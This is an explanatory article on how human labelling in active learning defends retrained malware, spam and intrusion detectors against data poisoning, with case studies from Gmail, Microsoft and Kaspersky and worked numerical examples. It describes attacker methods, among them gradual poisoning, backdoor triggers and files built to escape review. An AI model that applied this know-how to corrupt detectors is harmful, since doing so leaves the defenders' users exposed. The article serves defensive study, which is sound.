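# Active learning with human labelling as a defence against poisoning in online security models

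## How attackers reach the training data of a security model

An online security model detects malware, intrusions, spam or fraud, and its operator retrains it repeatedly on data that arrives during use. Retraining keeps the model current, but some of the training data comes from the people the model is meant to stop. An attacker poisons the model by placing data in the training set so that the retrained model makes errors the attacker wants. A poisoned malware detector may accept a program it should block, and a poisoned spam filter may block a company's ordinary mail.

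One defence is active learning, in which the system chooses unlabelled inputs for a human expert to label and the operator retrains the model on those labels. Papers call this expert the analyst, the reviewer or the oracle. The rule that picks the inputs, called the query strategy, may favour those on which the model is unsure or those that look unlike anything in the training data. The review budget is the number of inputs that analysts can label in a given period. Since this budget is usually tiny compared with the stream of arriving data, the query strategy largely determines which inputs analysts see. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, calls active learning the predominant technique for keeping detectors up to date, and its use against poisoning builds on that older purpose. Most of the experimental evidence concerns malware, and in most of it the experimenters simulate the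 analyst by revealing a stored label whenever the query strategy selects an input.

### Why detectors need retraining

Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in what separates malicious from benign, that makes an old model less accurate. Malware can drift even when nobody is trying to fool a detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites three causes identified by Singh and colleagues: malware authors fix faults and add functions; new compilers and libraries change the finished file even where the author changed nothing; and authors disguise their programs to escape detection. Authors can tailor the disguise to existing detectors. According to *Trident*, malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus engines, and revise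 the code until no engine flags it.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on 23,190 Android malware samples sorted by date: training a model once, retraining it on every new batch of 50 samples, and retraining it only when a statistical alarm signalled that the data had changed. Retraining on an alarm was far more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on every batch. The size of the gain calls for some caution because the never-retrained model had learned from just 30 samples of each class, the models told malware families apart rather than malware from benign software, and the researchers tuned each model on its own test data, which they describe as giving an upper bound on performance.

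Their alarms need no labels because they depend only on the features of the incoming files, but the retraining that follows does need them. In this experiment, the dataset supplied the family name of every sample, but a working detector is not given these labels.

### From an arriving email to a training example

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article from the security company Kaspersky, traces the path of a single email into a training set. The model is DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious mail while the company updates its spam rules. When an email reaches one of Kaspersky's clients, the Anti-Spam engine scans it and returns a verdict. If the client has consented to data processing, the engine sends the email's technical headers and the verdict to Kaspersky's cloud network, and from there they go into a repository. At the next retraining,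 the headers serve as the training example and the verdict as its label. If the retrained model passes its tests, the company releases it and the cycle starts again.

No one reads the emails before they become training examples, so anyone who can send mail to a client can add one. The sender can also influence its label, because the engine bases the label on the whole message, while DeepQuarantine uses only the headers. If the body is blatant spam, the engine will label the example "spam" whatever its headers are.

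Kaspersky's pipeline takes its labels from a tool, which is one of four common sources. Another is the model itself, which assigns training labels in place of a person. These are called pseudo-labels, and using them avoids the expense of human labelling. An outsider cannot write a pseudo-label directly but can choose the input that the model labels. If the model misses a malicious file, that file can enter the next training set as benign and lead to further errors.

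Antivirus engines and similar tools provide labels from outside the model. These labels are cheap and plentiful, and malware detectors rely on them heavily, but Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show that attackers can make the engines flag harmless files as malicious. Mail services also collect reports from their users. These are the easiest labels for an outsider to supply, because anyone who controls an account can press the "not spam" button.

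Analysts are the hardest source to influence, because an attacker cannot submit a label directly and must persuade a trained person who may examine the file in ways the model cannot. But the attacker still provides the evidence, and can send inputs that are difficult to judge or send a great many of them. Vendors automated labelling because there is too much malware for analysts to label, and each specimen circulates too briefly, as Batchelder and Jia (2013) explained for Microsoft in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting trade-off for an antivirus system that adapts continuously. Careful supervision hardens the system against deception but impedes the accurate detection of new malware.

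### What poisoning does to a model

A successful poisoning attack changes the model itself, which then repeats the attacker's error on every matching input until someone repairs the training data. In evasion, the attacker instead alters an input until the existing model misjudges it, and the model stays the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" ones, which only probe or exploit a finished model. The current taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, also separates evasion from poisoning, according to an OECD summary. In a retrained system, evasion can lead to poisoning, since an input that fools the model may become a wrongly labelled training example.

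Label-flip poisoning gives training examples the wrong label, marking malware as benign or the reverse. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim et al., 2021) distinguishes random flips, which lower accuracy across all classes, from chosen flips, which leave overall accuracy mostly intact but are meant to cause errors in one class. Human review has the most obvious value against this kind of poisoning, because a correct human label undoes a flipped one.

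Clean-label poisoning is harder to stop with human labelling because every example carries its correct label and the harm comes from its features. Huang and colleagues give a case from SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. In their experiments, the attacker sent spam containing a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. Training on these messages as spam raised the spam score of every word they contained, so the filter began to catch legitimate mail that used the same words. An analyst who correctly labelled the messages as spam would not have prevented the damage.

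Attackers also differ in what they want from the altered model. The stuffed messages degraded the filter as a whole, so that it misclassified enough good mail that a user might switch it off. Huang and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, in which the attacker guessed some of the words in one expected email and tried to have that email filtered. An attacker can instead want a targeted blind spot, a small region where the detector passes what it should stop. A backdoor is a blind spot with a trigger, meaning that the model errs when a particular marker is present and otherwise behaves normally. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) points out that this normal behaviour matters to the attacker, because a general fall in accuracy could reveal the poisoning.

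Regular retraining also lets a patient attacker poison a model gradually. Huang and colleagues studied a detector of denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) that learned the normal pattern of traffic in a backbone network without labels and reported large departures from it. The simulated attacker added extra traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that large swings on that route came to look normal, and increased the amount by a fixed factor every week. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% sharply raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Each retraining included the previous week's poison in the baseline, and a check that compared only one week with the next would have found little change.

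### Measuring a detector

The table of counts below shows how researchers score detectors and why plain accuracy misleads. The counts come from a Microsoft malware model tested on newer data than it was trained on. Parikh, Stewart and Treit (2018) presented them at the Black Hat security conference in *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*.

| | Flagged | Passed |
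|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2,177 | 21,182 |
| Benign | 14,004 | 2,097,228 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs caught: 2,177 of 23,359, or 9.3%. (Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate.) The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs wrongly flagged: 14,004 of 2,111,232, or 0.7%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious: 2,177 of 16,181, or 13.5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate,

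F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate),

which comes to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy, meanwhile, was 98.4%. A detector that passed every file without looking would have scored 98.9%, because almost all the files were benign.

Measures better than accuracy, such as precision and detection rate, can still miss a targeted attack. In an experiment reported on Securelist, Kaspersky's staff poisoned DeepQuarantine to make it quarantine one chosen company's mail. They added headers that imitated the company's mail and were labelled as spam, making up 0.1% to 10% of the data. Precision and detection rate hardly changed, but once the poisoned share passed 5%, the model tended strongly to quarantine the company's real mail. A share of 0.1% was enough when the poisoned headers also carried a marker that would appear in the company's mail on a given day.

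The figures barely changed for two reasons. One company's mail is a tiny share of the total, and the experimenters had poisoned the same proportion of the test data as of the training data. This would also happen in service, where both come from one pipeline, and it meant that the model scored well by agreeing with the attacker's labels. Kaspersky's staff had more success comparing the distributions of the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail, which exposed most of the poisoned models but not those with a marker set to take effect a year later. A few correctly labelled emails from the affected company would have revealed the problem immediately, but only if someone had known to pick them.

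### Documented attacks on deployed filters

Little has been published about real poisoning attacks. Most of it consists of short accounts by the companies attacked, which have reasons to withhold details.

The clearest case is Gmail, where some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge quantities of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account of Google's work against abuse. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far any of them succeeded. He recommends precautions including limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data and testing each new model before release against a curated set of examples that it must classify correctly.

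In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts, which let them keep using the same sending addresses for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. At that scale, an operator who trains on user reports cannot assume they are honest and needs another check on the labels.

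On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product wrongly identified three legitimate programs as malicious, including a printer installer. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but they affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, traced the failure to hundreds of harmless files that had arrived the day before, crafted to contain fragments of antivirus vendors' own detection patterns. The automated system classified these files as malware and wrote detections that also matched legitimate software. The attack targeted automated classification and signature writing, and Microsoft does not say that it affected a retrained statistical model, so it closely resembles the poisoning defined above but does not strictly qualify. The route was still the same, because an outsider submitted files, a tool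 labelled them wrongly, and the product acted on the labels. Crafted files can also spread between organisations because vendors, aggregators and testers share samples. Batchelder and Jia found two from the wider campaign in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that evaluates antivirus products.

In a later Microsoft case, attackers did reach the training data of machine-learning models. Parikh and colleagues recount that in 2017, attackers generated artificial traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. They had guessed several of the main features that the models used. Microsoft's team built additional models on other features and used the combined models to remove the fake traffic from the training data. The remedy was more automation, and neither this account nor Google's includes a measurement of how much analysts'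 labels would have helped.

Surveys add little further evidence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners and found that poisoning does occur, though attacks on machine learning seemed less common than ordinary security incidents. Only about a tenth of the respondents worked for IT security organisations, so the result is weak evidence about malware or spam detectors. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) concludes that the number of organisations vulnerable to poisoning is unknown, and that researchers tend to assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of the training data.

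Kaspersky's figures suggest how much that assumption matters. In a training set of 100 million emails, poisoning 5% takes five million messages, which Securelist expects monitoring would probably catch. The version with a marker needed 0.1%, or 100,000 messages, which is a modest number for a spammer with a botnet but far more than a team of analysts could read.

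## What a human label changes when the detector is retrained

Analysts can label only a small part of the stream, so review protects a detector only if a few labels have a large effect on the next model. That effect depends partly on what the system does with unreviewed files and partly on how much weight training gives the analysts' labels.

### From an arriving file to the next model

The review loop has seven steps, although some systems merge or skip a few of them.

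1. The current model scores each arriving input, and the score decides the verdict.
2. A filter settles the cases that seem not to need a person. It may trust antivirus engines that agree with one another, or the model itself where the score is extreme.
3. The query strategy ranks the remaining inputs and sends as many to the analyst as the review budget allows.
4. The analyst examines these inputs and labels them.
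5. The system assembles the training set. It gives every example a label and a weight, which sets how much an error on that example counts during training.
6. The training procedure fits a new model to the weighted examples.
7. The operator tests the new model and, if it passes, deploys it in place of the old one.

In textbook active learning, the model retrains after every label. Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues, in *Certainly Uncertain*, considered this impractical for network monitoring, where traffic arrives continuously, and retrained after each batch instead. In their simulations, an analyst labelled the inputs that the model classified with low confidence. They tried two policies for the rest. One added them to the training set with the model's verdict as a pseudo-label. The other discarded them, so after the initial training the model learned only from examples the analyst had labelled.

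If the system keeps the model's confident verdicts as pseudo-labels, any attack that the model confidently misses enters the training set without human review. Discarding those verdicts ensures that a person sees every new training example, but the model then learns nothing from most of the traffic.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives each file a score and flags every file above a threshold. Retraining sets the threshold midway between the mean scores of the benign and malicious training files. If 100 benign files have a mean score of 2 and 100 malicious files have a mean score of 10, the threshold is 6.

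An attacker now sends twenty malicious files at 5.5, and all of them pass. If the system uses the model's own predictions as training labels, the twenty files join the benign class and raise its mean to 310/120, or 2.58. The threshold moves to 6.29, so malware at 6.2, which the old model caught, now gets through. If the attacker then sends twenty files at 6.2, the model labels those benign as well, and the threshold rises to 6.55.

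The table gives the threshold after the first twenty files under different treatments.

| Treatment of the twenty files | Benign mean | Malicious mean | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled benign by the model | 2.58 | 10.00 | 6.29 |
| All kept out of training | 2.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| Ten corrected by an analyst, ten left as benign | 2.32 | 9.59 | 5.95 |
| Ten corrected, ten kept out | 2.00 | 9.59 | 5.80 |
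| All twenty corrected | 2.00 | 9.25 | 5.63 |
| Ten corrected and counted five times each, ten left as benign | 2.32 | 8.50 | 5.41 |

Correcting a label removes a misleading example from the benign class and adds a useful one to the malicious class, so ten corrections are enough here to outweigh the ten remaining errors. But even when the analyst corrects all twenty labels, the threshold falls only to 5.63 and the same files at 5.5 still pass, because the hundred older malicious examples keep the malicious mean too high.

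Giving the analyst's labels extra weight solves this. When each of the ten labels counts five times, the threshold falls to 5.41 and the detector catches the attacker's files, even though ten of them are still in the training set as benign. But any benign file between 5.41 and 6 now sets off a false alarm. The extra weight also amplifies the analyst's mistakes. If the analyst had wrongly confirmed those ten files as benign, with the same weight, the threshold would have risen to 6.66, which is worse than having no review.

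Keeping files out of training prevents damage but doesn't improve the model. The threshold stays at 6, so the attack still works but gets no easier. Unlike the other two methods, exclusion can help even when the label is already right. In the SpamBayes attack, spam stuffed with ordinary words harmed the filter even though it was correctly labelled. Giving that label more weight would have increased the harm, but an analyst who noticed the stuffing could have removed the messages from the training set.

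Real detectors use thousands of features and do not set their boundaries by averaging, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to those in real detectors. But retraining a real detector also requires giving a few reviewed labels enough weight to affect the result when most labels are unreviewed.

### A malware detector with simulated reviewers

In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) built the whole labelling and retraining loop and ran it on 1.1 million distinct programs that users had submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. This was about 1% of the site's submissions in that period. For each program they had features of the file, a record of what it did when run in a sandbox (an isolated machine for observing suspicious software), and dated verdicts from antivirus engines. They trained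 an initial model on the first year of data, then retrained it every week for the remaining eighteen months and tested each new model on the following week's files.

For ground truth, the experimenters counted a program as malicious if at least four of 32 antivirus engines flagged it in its latest scan. They had VirusTotal rescan the doubtful programs in February and March 2015, at least eight months after the programs first appeared. No human analyst took part. When the query strategy selected a program, the experimenters revealed this later verdict as the reviewer's label.

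#### How the system assigned training labels

At each retraining, the system first checked the antivirus verdicts available at the time. If the engines agreed that a program was malicious, it used that label without review. It did not rely on the engines when they found nothing, because they miss new malware much more often than they flag harmless software. Among programs scanned more than once, 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost that many.

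The current model then scored the undetected programs. Any program scoring above 1.25 was automatically labelled malicious in the training set, a step Miller and colleagues call auto-relabelling. This is one-way pseudo-labelling, since the model could add a malicious label but could not remove one from a file that the engines had flagged.

The remaining programs were candidates for review, and any that the reviewer did not see went into training as benign. A review could therefore change a label only if it found malware. For this reason, the researchers designed their query strategy, "maliciousness", to send the reviewer the programs with the highest scores below 1.25. Suppose two programs score 0.1 and 1.1, the decision boundary is at zero, and there is time to review only one. Uncertainty sampling picks the program at 0.1 because it is nearer the boundary, while maliciousness picks the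 one at 1.1 because it is more likely to be malware that would otherwise enter the training set as benign.

#### How the reviewer's labels gained weight

The detector was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a program by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*. Training looks for the feature weights **w** that make the following total as small as possible:

0.16 × Σ *v* log(1 + e^*s*) over benign programs + 0.0048 × Σ log(1 + e^(−*s*)) over malicious programs + ½‖**w**‖²

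Both sums penalise scores on the wrong side of zero. A benign program adds almost nothing to the total if its score is far below zero, and adds more as the score rises. The reverse holds for a malicious program. The last term discourages large feature weights. The factor *v* is 10 for a program that the reviewer has labelled benign and 1 for every other benign program, so a benign program with a score of 1 adds 2.10 to the total if it has been reviewed and 0.21 if it has not.

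Only the reviewers' benign labels carry this extra weight. Miller and colleagues found that this worked better. The reason is that the query strategy selects programs with high scores, so a benign program in the selection usually sits on the malicious side of the boundary, and it takes a large weight to move it across. This suits a detector that must avoid false alarms, but it is awkward as a defence against poisoning. If a reviewer catches malware that was about to enter the training set as benign, the corrected label counts no more than any other malicious label, whereas malware that a reviewer mistakenly passes counts as much as ten ordinary benign examples.

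#### What the reviews achieved

With no reviews, the detector caught 72% of malicious programs at a false positive rate of 0.5%, about as good as the best engines on VirusTotal. An average of 10 reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. The first ten daily reviews added half a percentage point each, compared with about a sixth of a point for each of the next seventy. Going beyond 80 could add little, because the detector already performed almost as well as it did with correct labels on the entire training set. Miller and colleagues warn that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews to get the full benefit.

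Review also helped with new malware. The data included 6,873 malicious programs that every engine missed when they first appeared. With 80 reviews a day and the threshold set for an overall false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 44% of them. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of benign programs on their first appearance, twice the overall rate, because it had not yet trained on those programs.

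With the same budget, uncertainty sampling had a detection rate 17 percentage points below that of the full system at the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. The full system combines the researchers' techniques, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the query strategy. But it suggests that a rule designed for a system in which people supply all the labels works poorly when most labels come from elsewhere. Sending analysts more malware is not enough to improve the detector either. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work by Nissim and colleagues, whose query strategies gave the reviewer more malicious files than uncertainty sampling did but produced no better detectors.

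The researchers modelled imperfect reviewers by making the simulated labels wrong at random. They set separate error rates for malicious and benign programs, reasoning that malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, while harmless programs seldom look malicious. With reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign programs as malicious, the detection rate was 82%, seven points lower than with perfect reviewers and ten points higher than with no review. When reviewers recognised 80% of malware, detection fell by five points, measured at a 1% false positive rate. These results are encouraging about ordinary mistakes but less informative about an attacker, who would look for files that analysts misjudge and send more of them.

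#### Labels from the future

Because the verdicts were dated, Miller and colleagues could measure a flaw in how malware detectors are usually tested. Researchers commonly collect antivirus labels long after the files appeared and use them for both training and testing, so the detector trains on labels that nobody had at the time. When Miller and colleagues did this with their own system, without any reviews, detection at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 91%. Training only on files older than the test files did not prevent the inflation if the labels on those files came from later scans.

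Waiting for better labels made up part of the difference. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector without reviews caught 76% of malware when each retraining used only the verdicts available at the time. It caught 80% if the final label for every file arrived four weeks after the file, and 84% if the label arrived after one week.

The inflation is also relevant to the main result. Only eighty reviews a day recovered 17 of the 19 points that separate a detector with contemporary labels from one with perfect labels. But the simulated reviewer's answers came from scans made months later. A real analyst would have to reach, from a new file, the verdict that the antivirus industry would agree on only after long exposure to it. The figure of 89% shows how much such labels help the detector, but the researchers left to future work whether analysts could supply them that quickly.

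#### Where poison could still enter

The malware in this experiment came from real authors trying to avoid detection, but nobody was deliberately poisoning the detector. An attacker who tried could exploit weaknesses in the design, most obviously the default label. Once the week's review budget is spent, every remaining program enters the training set as benign, so malware is labelled benign if it scores below the last program the reviewer saw. Discarding those programs would remove nearly all of the system's benign examples, leaving it to learn what harmless software looks like from a few dozen reviews a day.

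The filters still let attackers get harmless files labelled as malicious. In 2013, attackers misled Microsoft's automated system with harmless files crafted to resemble malware. Files like these would enter this training set with a malicious label, because the reviewer never sees a program that the engines agree is malicious. Auto-relabelling also gives that label to any harmless file that an attacker can push above a score of 1.25. To close these gaps, an operator would have to send the reviewer some files whose labels look settled, which the maliciousness strategy does not do.

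### When the model supplies the labels

Some detectors retrain on pseudo-labels instead of labels from analysts. *DroidEvolver* describes an Android malware detector that needs no correct labels after its initial training. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *MORPH* that it keeps a pool of five models and uses their combined prediction as the label for each new app. When a model drifts away from the group, the detector updates it to agree with the others. This can repair a fault in one model, but if all five miss a new kind of malware, the combined prediction is wrong and the update reinforces the error.

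The original test of DroidEvolver used 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, a nearly even split, although benign apps are far more common in practice. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined the system in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, its performance dropped suddenly and severely once Kan and colleagues corrected biases such as this ratio. Researchers call it self-poisoning when a model's own mistakes corrupt its training, as an attacker's poisoned data would. *LFreeDA* (2025) adds that the errors can spread quickly when drift is severe. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but it also deteriorated after a short period when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

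Alam and colleagues measured several such detectors on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs from 2018. They trained each detector on January's files with correct labels, then let it update itself on the files from February to December. DroidEvolver++ had an average false positive rate of 24.9% and missed 22.8% of malware. Three conventional models that never updated had false positive rates between 3.5% and 5.7%, and missed between 11.4% and 21.7% of malware. An adaptive random forest, which combines many decision trees and adjusts them as data arrives, flagged 91.8% of benign programs, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary random forest left unchanged since January.

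Pseudo-labels may not fully explain these gaps. DroidEvolver++ uses simpler, linear models, and neither it nor the adaptive forest reuses the original training data when it updates. The researchers had also tuned all the methods on a different set of Windows programs. Still, both detectors would have done better on this data without updating, even though no attacker was involved.

Self-training can also fail late. On Android apps from July 2013 to December 2018, a self-training method called Insomnia performed fairly steadily for the first two years and then declined sharply, so an operator who judged it on its first year would have seen no problem.

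More careful self-training can help. ADAPT, a method proposed by Alam and colleagues, accepts a prediction as a training label only above a confidence threshold. It sets separate thresholds for malicious and benign predictions because malware drifts more. The researchers compared models that never updated, updated with ADAPT, or received the correct label for every new file. On one Android dataset, a decision-tree model had F1 scores of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.68 respectively. On the other, a neural network had scores of 0.57, 0.77 and 0.89. Self-training therefore achieved between half and two-thirds of the improvement that correct labels brought. The Windows data drifted less, and self-training sometimes matched the results from correct labels.

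A confidence threshold offers less protection against deliberate evasion. It removes cases where the model is uncertain, but a malicious file built to resemble ordinary software may get a confident benign verdict and pass. An analyst who looks beyond the model's features can still catch it.

In *Autonomous Learning for Detection of JavaScript Attacks*, Schwenk, Bikadorov and colleagues (2012) used five months of data to test a system that also worked without analysts but took its labels from other automated tools. (Miller and colleagues mistakenly describe it as retraining on its own output.) Its benign examples were popular web pages that were not on a Google blacklist, and its malicious examples were suspicious pages that had attacked a honeypot, a browser set up as bait. A detector retrained weekly on these labels caught 67% of malicious pages, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

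The detector caught 93% of the 890 malicious pages that two antivirus products both flagged. Schwenk and colleagues use this subset as a substitute for manually checked data. The 93% figure probably overstates what human checking would achieve, because pages that both products recognise are likely to be easier to detect.

A human label could fix some of the system's errors. When the researchers examined the detector's apparent false positives, many turned out to be malicious pages that the blacklist had missed. No label could fix other errors, because the system recorded a page's features on a separate visit, sometimes hours after the page had attacked the honeypot. By then the attack code might be gone or might not run in the second tool. In such cases, the page was correctly labelled as malicious, but the features stored with that label showed no malicious behaviour. Confirming the label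 would not improve the model, so an analyst would have to remove the example or have the page recorded again.

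## Choosing inputs by how unsure the model is

The maliciousness strategy sends analysts the files most likely to be malware. Most query strategies instead select inputs that the current model cannot classify with confidence, because labels are most useful there. These strategies rely on the model's own output, so most of them take little compute and are easy to add to any detector. This reliance also limits them as a defence against poisoning, because an attacker who has already corrupted the model has also distorted the choice of inputs to label.

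### Measures of uncertainty

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to class y for input x, and call the two most likely classes y₁ and y₂. Uncertainty sampling has three common forms:

- Least confidence picks the input with the largest value of 1 − p(y₁|x).
- Margin picks the input with the smallest value of p(y₁|x) − p(y₂|x).
- Entropy picks the input with the largest value of −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), summed over the classes.

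Least confidence, margin and entropy can rank inputs differently when there are three or more classes, such as malware families. Suppose one file has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin selects the first file because its top two probabilities are nearly equal, while least confidence and entropy select the second because its probabilities are more spread out. With only two classes, all three measures depend only on how far the malware probability is from 0.5, so they rank every input identically.

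The formulas give the highest uncertainty to a score of 0.5, even if the detector's threshold is elsewhere. An operator who blocks only files scoring above 0.9, to limit false alarms, would have to adjust the formulas to select the files nearest that threshold for review.

### Disagreement among several models

Query by committee trains several models on the same labelled data, for example each on a different random sample of it, and picks the inputs on which they disagree. If V(y) of the M models vote for class y, the vote entropy is

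−Σ (V(y)/M) log(V(y)/M)

This is zero for a unanimous vote and largest for an even split. A finer measure uses the probabilities behind the votes. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between each model's output pₘ and the committee's mean output p̄:

(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y|x) log(pₘ(y|x) / p̄(y|x))

A file scores high if the models' predictions are confident but conflict with one another. If they all give it a probability of about 0.5, it scores close to zero, although uncertainty sampling would put it at the top of the queue.

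### Expected utility

Uncertainty and disagreement measure doubt about one input, which is only a rough guide to how much its label would improve the model. Expected utility estimates the improvement directly, by retraining the model with each label the input might turn out to have. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a study of active learning under attack, defines the utility of input xᵢ as

U(xᵢ) = Σ_y p(y|xᵢ) G(i, y)

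G(i, y) = (1/N) [ Σ p′(yⱼ|xⱼ) over labelled inputs + Σ Σ_yⱼ p(yⱼ|xⱼ) p′(yⱼ|xⱼ) over unlabelled inputs ]

Here p′ is the output of the model retrained with xᵢ labelled y, N is the total number of inputs, and xᵢ counts as labelled. G is therefore the average probability that the retrained model gives to the right answers. For unlabelled inputs, the current model's probabilities are used in place of the unknown right answers.

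This method requires retraining the model once for every possible label of every candidate, which is impractical for a large stream. It also weights each label by the current model's p(y|xᵢ), so a label to which the model assigns a very low probability counts for very little, however much that label would change the model.

### Random choice and diversity

Random selection is the baseline that a more sophisticated rule must outperform. It ignores the model, so a file that the model misclassifies with high confidence is as likely to be reviewed as any other.

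Malware often arrives as many slight variants of one program, and if the model is unsure about one variant, it is probably unsure about the rest. An analyst who labels the most uncertain inputs first may therefore label the same program over and over. Diversity rules address this by spreading the labelling budget across dissimilar inputs. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*.

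CoreSet ignores uncertainty and repeatedly picks the input farthest from everything in the set S of inputs already chosen (S may also start with the labelled data):

x* = argmax over x of min over z in S of ‖x − z‖

CLUE groups the inputs into clusters, giving uncertain inputs more influence over where each cluster's centre lies, and picks the input nearest each centre. BADGE represents each input by a vector with one part for each class i,

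gᵢ(x) = (p(i|x) − 1[i = y₁]) x

where 1[i = y₁] is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. It then picks inputs one at a time, favouring those whose vectors are far from the ones already picked. A confident prediction makes the vector short, so confident inputs bunch together near zero and BADGE rarely picks them. Near-duplicates have almost the same vector, so picking one makes the others unlikely choices.

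### Five files and a budget of two

Suppose five files arrive and the analyst has time to label two. File B is a slightly altered copy of A. File E is malware that the attacker has built to look harmless. A committee of three models votes on each file, and the mean of their outputs is the malware probability p.

| File | p | Committee's outputs | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Vote entropy (bits) | Expected utility |
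|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.958 | 0.918 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.45, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.722 | 0.918 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sent to the analyst | | | A, B | A, B | A, B | C, D | D, A |

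All three uncertainty measures use the whole labelling budget on near-duplicates of one program. A rule that ranks by uncertainty but skips near-duplicates would select A and C. The committee splits two to one on both C and D, but the divergence measure scores C well above D (0.57 bits against 0.28) because the models' predictions differ more on C.

The expected utilities are assumed values, since they depend on retraining as well as p. For E, suppose G would be 0.95 if the analyst found malware and 0.70 if the file proved benign. Finding malware in E would be the most useful result of any review in the table, but the model gives it a probability of only 3%. The expected utility is therefore 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.71, the lowest of the five.

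Only random choice gives E a real chance of review, at two in five. If analysts review a random 1% of the files in a stream, a single poisoned file has a 1% chance of being seen, but the chance that they see at least one of 100 poisoned files is about 63%.

### Which poison reaches the analyst

Uncertainty sampling is well suited to catching poison that moves the boundary in small steps. In the earlier threshold example, the attacker's files scored close enough to the threshold to rank high for review. If the analyst labels them correctly, they don't produce the boundary shift that the attacker needs for the next step.

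Reviewers don't see poison that lies far inside the benign region, such as malware that closely imitates ordinary software or files carrying the trigger of a backdoor that already works. A committee may do better against a backdoor if some of its models trained on subsets of the data with little of the poison, because those models may still recognise the file as malware. If every model has learned the same error, they all label the file benign and it goes unreviewed.

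Uncertainty sampling also ignores any label that arrives with an input. When a spammer reports blatant spam as "not spam", the model may still give it a spam probability of 0.99, so the message isn't selected for human labelling. Comparing the reported label with the model's score would reveal the conflict. Clean-label poison can harm the model even when it is selected, because its label is correct and a human labeller would confirm it.

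### Adding anomalous inputs to the queue

A probability near 0 or 1 can mean that an input resembles many training examples. It can also mean that the input lies far from the boundary, in a region where the model had no examples at all. Stokes, Platt and colleagues (2008), in *ALADIN*, designed a network intrusion detector at Microsoft that fills half the review queue with uncertain traffic and half with anomalous traffic for this reason. The system assigns each unlabelled record to its most likely class c and scores it by

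−Σⱼ log p(xⱼ|c)

where xⱼ is the record's jth feature. The score is high when the features are rare within that class, however confident the classifier is. The system draws from every class in turn so that common traffic does not crowd out the rest.

The researchers tested it on 100,000 records from KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of network connections, using the stored labels as the analyst's answers. The records covered 20 classes of traffic, but the ten starting labels covered only three. The system had found 18 classes after four rounds of 100 labels each. The same classifier without the anomalous half found 16 over the whole test, and a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, choosing records by uncertainty alone, found six.

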